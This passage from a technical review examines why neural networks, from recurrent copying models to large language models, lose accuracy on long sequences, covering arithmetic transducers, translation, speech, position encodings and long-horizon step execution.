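For a range of 60 and a string of 120 symbols, the formula gives an accuracy of 75%. Measured accuracies differed from the formula's values by 0.27 percentage points on average. Under this rule, full-sequence accuracy stays at 100% up to the memory limit and then halves with each additional symbol.

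### Learning a procedure from its steps

The networks described so far mostly had to discover a procedure from correct answers. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, instead trained networks on the steps of a procedure. Their network, a differentiable finite-state transducer, works on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and then moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. Its hidden state changes by

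hₜ = A[xₜ]hₜ₋₁

where xₜ is the symbol it has just read and A[xₜ] is a learned matrix for that symbol. Two further matrices for each symbol determine what to write and where to move.

The researchers wrote programs that add and multiply by the methods taught in school, and recorded every symbol the programs read or wrote and every move they made. The network learned to predict these actions without being given the programs' internal states. This supervision makes a long calculation resemble stepwise copying, with one action for each symbol read, but the network must also track which part of the procedure it is in.

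In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), Papazov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to add binary numbers from only 25 recorded calculations, with numbers of at most three digits. The best networks made no errors at 5,000 digits, the longest length tested. For binary multiplication, the training numbers had at most five digits, and the best networks made no errors at 1,000 digits, again the longest length tested. Networks trained on decimal arithmetic reached the same lengths but needed more examples, with 250 recorded calculations for addition and 10,000 for multiplication.

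Adding two 5,000-digit numbers, both all nines, takes 50,070,010 steps, and the successful networks got every step right. With a constant error rate, a network would need to make fewer than about one error in 72 million steps to have even a 50% chance of doing this. The network also depends on its own outputs, because the symbols it writes on the grid become inputs when it returns to those cells.

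The researchers tested numbers with repeated digits because tests on random numbers can miss failures. An earlier network, the Neural GPU, learned binary arithmetic from problems and answers alone. Some versions solved random problems with 2,000-digit numbers, but Papazov and colleagues report that all of them failed on some highly regular numbers with only a few digits.

Ordinary simple RNNs and GRUs also reached the test limits in binary addition and multiplication when they had the same grid and recorded steps. This suggests that the external memory and detailed supervision matter more than the choice of recurrent network.

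The training data still fit wrong procedures as well as the right one. Papazov and colleagues constructed controllers that match every recorded step for numbers within the trained lengths but stop too early on longer ones. These controllers need only 14 states for addition and 38 for multiplication, compared with 11 and 32 for the correct ones. Many of the trained networks were large enough to represent the wrong rules, yet most of them learned to generalise. It is still unknown why gradient descent favoured the correct rules.

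Tests at 5,000 digits cannot establish that the networks are correct at every length, so the researchers also extracted finite-state controllers from trained networks and proved that these controllers add and multiply numbers of any length correctly. The proof extends to the networks themselves only if their hidden states keep following the extracted controller, an assumption the researchers support with tests.

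### Combining a string in pairs

Reducing the number of steps between a symbol and the answer also limits the effect of length. The log-depth recurrent unit, the new design in Pert and colleagues' comparison, combines neighbouring symbols into pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on until one vector represents the whole string. A string of 40 symbols takes six rounds and one of 500 takes nine. An ordinary recurrent network has to preserve information from the first of 500 symbols through 499 further updates.

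This works if the result does not depend on how the string is divided. For parity, the network can determine whether each half has an odd or even number of ones and combine the two answers. It would get the same result if it divided the string elsewhere. Operations with this property are called associative.

After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the network scored 100% on 18 of the 21 tasks when tested on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. It scored between 96.0% and 98.5% on the other three, which were to recognise correctly nested brackets up to a depth of 6, 8 or 12. Training on strings of up to 100 symbols raised accuracy on these three tasks to at least 99.9%. Pert and colleagues found that some combinations of bracket sequences were rare in the shorter strings, so the network may not have had enough chances to learn them.

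An associative operation is not enough by itself. Adding the vectors is associative but discards their order, and a network that did this scored only 32.6% on modular arithmetic. The full network also did worse beyond the trained lengths on ListOps, a task with nested operations on lists of numbers that no finite automaton can solve in general. More importantly for copying, the network gives a single answer for the whole string, so its success shows that a network can reliably summarise a long string but doesn't show that it can reproduce one.

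### What the designers supplied

In each of these experiments, gradient descent learned only part of the solution. The table shows what the designers provided through the network, the task or the training data.

| Network | What training had to find | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's stepwise network | How to write the current letter | One output step for every input letter |
| van Rossem and Saxe's parity network | Which hidden states to merge | Small initial weights and enough short strings |
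| Delétang and colleagues' tape network | When to read, write and move | The tape, a jump equal to the input length and a placeholder for each output symbol |
| He and Wu's network | How to move the counters and what to store | The counters, exact matching and a placeholder for each output symbol |
| Papazov and colleagues' transducer | The internal states behind the recorded steps | The grid and a complete record of the procedure on short examples |
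| Pert and colleagues' log-depth unit | How to combine two pieces | The order of combination, initial weights that favour associativity and a rule for ignoring padding |

The networks in the table that can reverse a string or write it twice have a separate memory with built-in rules for moving through it, and placeholders indicate how much to write. Wang's encoder-decoder models had neither when copying, so they had to learn how to store the string, how to find each letter again and when to stop from examples of 6 to 15 letters. The results with a separate memory show that gradient descent can learn to operate one at any length the memory allows, but not that it can create such a memory inside an ordinary hidden state.

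## Evidence from translation, speech and large language models

Systems that translate, transcribe speech or carry out instructions also tend to do worse on long sequences. Their results can be evidence that the failures occur outside artificial tasks, but are seldom enough to identify the cause, since long sentences differ from short ones in more than length.

### Recurrent translation

The first recurrent translation systems had this problem. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, trained encoder-decoder models without attention on English and French sentences of at most 30 words. Translation quality fell quickly as sentences got longer. It also fell as the number of unknown words rose, and longer sentences are more likely to contain unknown words.

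*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2015) introduced attention to deal with this problem. The table gives the paper's BLEU scores on a standard English–French test.

| Longest training sentence | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

The attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no loss of quality on sentences of 50 words or more. Attention had helped Wang's networks much less on long strings. One likely reason is that most words in a sentence are different, so the decoder can find the next one by its content, whereas a string of 30 letters has to repeat some of them. BLEU also gives credit for a partly correct translation, so it can hide errors that would count as failures in copying. Longer training sentences helped both models, but they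 also added training data, so the gain may not be due to length alone.

Attention did not completely solve the problem. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared an attention-based recurrent system with an older statistical system that translated phrase by phrase. The recurrent system was better overall but much worse on sentences of 80 or more tokens, where its translations were about 14% shorter than the reference.

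Some of this shortness comes from beam search, which translation systems usually use to choose an output. Beam search keeps several partial translations and returns the finished one with the highest total probability. Every added word multiplies that probability by a number below one, so a translation that leaves something out can score higher than a complete one. For example, four words with a probability of 0.5 each have a total probability of 0.063, while ten words with a probability of 0.7 each have a total of only 0.028. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, found that keeping more partial translations during the search often made the output worse, and that correcting its length, for example with a fixed bonus for every word, almost eliminated this effect.

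A copying network that decodes greedily stops early for a different reason. At each step it compares only the candidates for the next symbol, so it stops when it gives the stop symbol a higher probability than any letter.

### Speech and position

In *Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition*, Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2015) found a failure much closer to the one in copying. They trained a recurrent network to turn recordings of single sentences into phonemes, the sound units of a language. With the kind of attention used in translation, the network had a phoneme error rate of 18.7%, meaning that correcting its output took 18.7 insertions, deletions and substitutions per 100 phonemes in the reference. But it worked only on utterances about as long as those in training.

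Examining the network showed that it had learned to track its absolute position in the recording, which works only for positions it encountered in training. The same weakness could explain why copying networks with attention fail on strings slightly longer than those they were trained on.

Chorowski and colleagues fixed this problem by letting the attention mechanism use its own weights from the previous step, so that it could move on from its last position. The phoneme error rate was then 18% on single utterances and 20% on utterances ten times as long. They made the long utterances by repeating recordings, so the speech was no harder. Although the error rate hardly changed with length, almost no long transcript would be entirely correct at that rate.

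Battenberg, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2020) studied systems that read text aloud in *Location-Relative Attention Mechanisms for Robust Long-Form Speech Synthesis*. Existing systems lost their place more often on text unlike their training data. Systems using two kinds of attention that moved through the text by location, not content, could handle very long utterances and still sounded natural on short ones. In string copying, too, position-tracking attention had worked best when content could not disturb its record of the last position.

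### From spelling to pronunciation

In one practical case, researchers applied the constant-rate formula themselves. Dekel and Fernandez (2024), in *Exploring the Benefits of Tokenization of Discrete Acoustic Units*, trained models to turn written paragraphs into phonetic symbols. The models were transformers, not recurrent networks, but they also wrote one symbol at a time. Dekel and Fernandez shortened the outputs by merging symbols that often occur together into single units, which reduced the average length from 872 to 300. The error rate per unit rose from 0.097% to 0.14%, because the model had more units to choose from. The formula gives these chances of a fully correct output:

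(1 − 0.00097)⁸⁷² ≈ 43%

(1 − 0.0014)³⁰⁰ ≈ 66%

By this formula, merging would have helped as long as the error rate stayed below about 0.28%, nearly three times the original rate.

Dekel and Fernandez calculated the two percentages from average error rates and did not report how many outputs were fully correct. They also call their assumption of equal and independent errors unrealistic. The assumption matters because their rates appear to be averages over all units, including those that follow a mistake. At an error rate of 0.097%, a paragraph of 872 units has 0.85 errors on average. With that average, the share of perfect paragraphs could be anywhere from 15%, if no paragraph had more than one error, to more than 99%, if the errors were all crowded into a few paragraphs.

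The share of words with errors fell from 0.83% to 0.46% with the shorter outputs. This supports the recommendation to merge units, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because merging also made the units more equal in frequency, which may itself help a network learn.

The benefit of merging was much larger when they trained models to turn text into units of sound, with 50 units per second of speech. The character error rate, measured by transcribing the resulting speech, fell from 88% to 3.2% with merging. Neighbouring units are often identical, and Dekel and Fernandez suggest that merging them makes a network less dependent on the correct previous unit it receives under teacher forcing. However, the model without merging had not learned the task well enough by the end of training to produce stable sequences, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect.

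### Transformers and output length

Transformers have no hidden state that passes from one input symbol to the next, so they do not have to fit a whole string into a fixed-size memory. They can still fail abruptly at new lengths. Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, trained a transformer to copy strings of zeros and ones that were 11 to 15 symbols long. It copied 100.0% of new strings of those lengths, 0.0% of strings of 16 to 20 symbols and 62.6% of strings of up to 10. As with Wang's networks, a constant error rate explains neither the sudden drop nor the failures on shorter strings.

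Only 63,488 binary strings have 11 to 15 symbols, and the training set had 28,000 of them. The perfect score at trained lengths is therefore weaker evidence of a general rule than Wang's results, because Wang's networks were trained on a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers on strings of 31 to 40 letters and examined what they wrote when they failed on longer strings. Models trained to copy a string, or to replace each a with b and each b with a, mostly wrote a correct beginning and then stopped too early. Models trained to reverse a string made mistakes from the start.

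To test whether the stop symbol was responsible, they padded every output to 70 symbols with a c followed by d's, so that the stop symbol always came at the same place in training. On longer strings, the models began the padding too early, so they had evidently learned how long the answer should be, whatever symbol marked its end. Zavoral and colleagues suggest blocking the ending symbols to see whether the models could continue correctly, but did not try this.

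The same problem occurs in translation. Variš and Bojar trained separate English–Czech models on outputs of 1 to 10 tokens, 11 to 20 tokens and so on. Each model did best on test sentences close to its training length, mainly because it produced translations of about the length it was trained on. The model trained on outputs of 71 to 80 tokens produced translations up to ten times too long when the reference had at most 10 tokens. It also had fewer than a million training sentences, compared with 30.9 million for the shortest group, so its poor scores may be partly due to a lack of data.

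In a further experiment, Variš and Bojar separated the effect of length from the difficulty of long sentences by joining short sentences end to end into training examples of 51 to 60 tokens. When each example joined two or three sentences, the models translated real sentences of that length about as well as a model trained on real long sentences. Training on outputs of the right length was apparently enough, even without grammatical links across the whole output. When each example joined about six very short sentences, quality fell on test sentences of more than 40 tokens, which suggests that a model also needs training examples with some longer links.

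### Copying by large language models

Large language models can copy ordinary text accurately, but they still have trouble copying repetitive text exactly. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus in June 2026. The models had to copy highly repetitive strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols, made up of only two distinct symbols, and to rewrite 200 to 500 numbers as a Python list. All five failed on a substantial share of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%.

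Another test kept the length at 1,000 symbols and varied only the amount of repetition. Three of the models copied less accurately when more of the repeated blocks were intact, so length was not the only cause of their errors. The models might also have copied more accurately with more reasoning, which Wen and colleagues kept low for Gemini and switched off for DeepSeek and Qwen.

The developers of these models do not publish the lengths of the copying examples in their training data, so it is unclear whether a string of 4,000 symbols is longer than any the models learned to copy. Wen and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by training their own language models, first on general text and then to copy strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The table gives the percentage of strings that models with 1.4 billion parameters copied perfectly.

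| Position encoding | About 1,000 symbols | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

RoPE, which most leading language models use, represents the distance between two symbols. If the RoPE model's error rate per symbol had been the same on strings of 2,000 symbols as on strings of 1,000, it would have copied 99.2% of the longer strings correctly. Its actual score implies an error rate about 160 times as high.

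The distance between a symbol and its copy depends on the length of the string, so a model with RoPE has to find the right symbol at a different distance for each length. 2D-RoPE instead gives each symbol a row and a column, starting a new row at every line break. If the copy starts on a new line, each copied symbol lines up with its original whatever the string's length. 2D-RoPE helps transformers in the same way that position-tracking attention helps recurrent networks, but it needs a suitable line break. Wen and colleagues also developed a version that learns where to start a new row.

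A small RoPE model that had copied strings of up to 100 symbols directed some of its attention to the markers around the string, apparently to work out positions, and some to places with similar neighbouring symbols. On a string longer than those in training, the attention to the markers broke up after the hundredth symbol. Matching neighbouring symbols cannot make up for this when the string is repetitive.

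On a long run of one letter, a model may be unable to detect that it has reached the end. *Copying Under Repetition* proves this for certain transformers in which the effect of distance on attention eventually stops changing. Because computers round numbers, after enough repetitions another copy of the letter leaves the scores for the next symbol unchanged. So if the model writes the last letter of a long run correctly, it will write that letter again instead of stopping. The proof does not cover RoPE, but small RoPE models also failed on long repetitive strings, even within their trained lengths.

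The researchers then trained a transformer that tracked its position with several repeating cycles. It copied with near-perfect accuracy up to about 5,005 symbols, where the combination of cycles starts again. Just beyond that length, accuracy fell sharply on random and moderately repetitive strings. As with He and Wu's counters, the limit came from the range of the position code rather than a gradual build-up of errors.

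### Long runs of simple steps

Copying is only one of the long tasks that language models perform. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked how many simple steps a model can carry out before it makes a mistake. If every step succeeds with probability p, and no mistake can be corrected, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

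The constant-rate formula, which LeCun used to argue against language models, also shows why small improvements in them can matter so much. Solving it for length shows that raising the accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long possible.

To test whether p stays constant, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without any written reasoning. Qwen3-32B, the best of the first models they tested, was almost perfect on the first turn but made a mistake within 15 turns in half of its runs. That implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. The first turn is easier, however, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number.

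Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. With an entirely correct history, models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but larger models lost less accuracy, and the largest remained almost perfect. More errors in the history lowered accuracy at turn 100, even for the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a language model tends to continue the pattern in its input, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

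Self-conditioning, like feedback in a copying network, cannot cause the first mistake, so it doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early. It matters more in tasks where a model can make some mistakes and still succeed.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Either their training, which rewarded correct results, or the removal of their earlier reasoning from the history could explain this. The models did not refer to their previous answers in the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues read. Removing old turns from the history also helped models that did not reason, but asking models to check their earlier answers did not reliably help.

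Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single answer. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps at an accuracy of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formula gives error rates of about 0.01% per step for GPT-5 and 0.19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the models could correct themselves while reasoning, these rates apply to the finished work, not to each symbol they wrote.

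These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer work has found the same difficulty. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy falls quickly on long puzzles even when each step is simple, and that larger models make fewer errors per step but still have the problem. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined how often agents recover from mistakes. Agents based on the small model Qwen3-8B made mistakes in 79% of runs on one test of multi-step tasks and 96% on another. Another language model judged that they later corrected 18.7% of the faulty steps. The assumption that mistakes are final is therefore too strict for this model, but fairly close to true.

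### Counters that hold and counters that slip

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, points out that a curve of successful runs falls even when the error rate is constant, so the curve alone cannot show whether the rate is rising. In October 2026, Serval instead reported the error rate at each stage of a 400-step task, separately for different parts of the work. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, had to number each record, add two numbers in it and recognise records it had already seen.

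A single error rate for the whole task would have hidden the differences between its parts. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Errors in recognising repeated records rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second, but some of the repeats in the second half were also much further from the originals, so the task had become harder as well as longer. The error rate for adding the two numbers changed little, though the data do not rule out a moderate rise.

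The numbering had been perfect, but it failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, even though the prompt at step 100 was only about 14% longer. The text had no clear effect on the additions. In another test, Serval raised one of the model's written numbers by 10, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message included a reminder of the right number, the model returned to the correct numbering within two steps.

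Each number is one more than the last, so the model may just have continued a visible pattern. Even so, the result shows that a model can take hundreds of dependent steps without error when the current value is written down and the next step is easy.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used a harder task, in which a model had to compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 interdependent tool calls. The researchers present their result as evidence against the view that errors must accumulate over such long tasks. But to make the arithmetic reliable, they had to obtain several answers for each basic operation and compare them. Serval notes that the model sometimes lost track of the current round, which it did not write down, unlike the record numbers in Serval's task.
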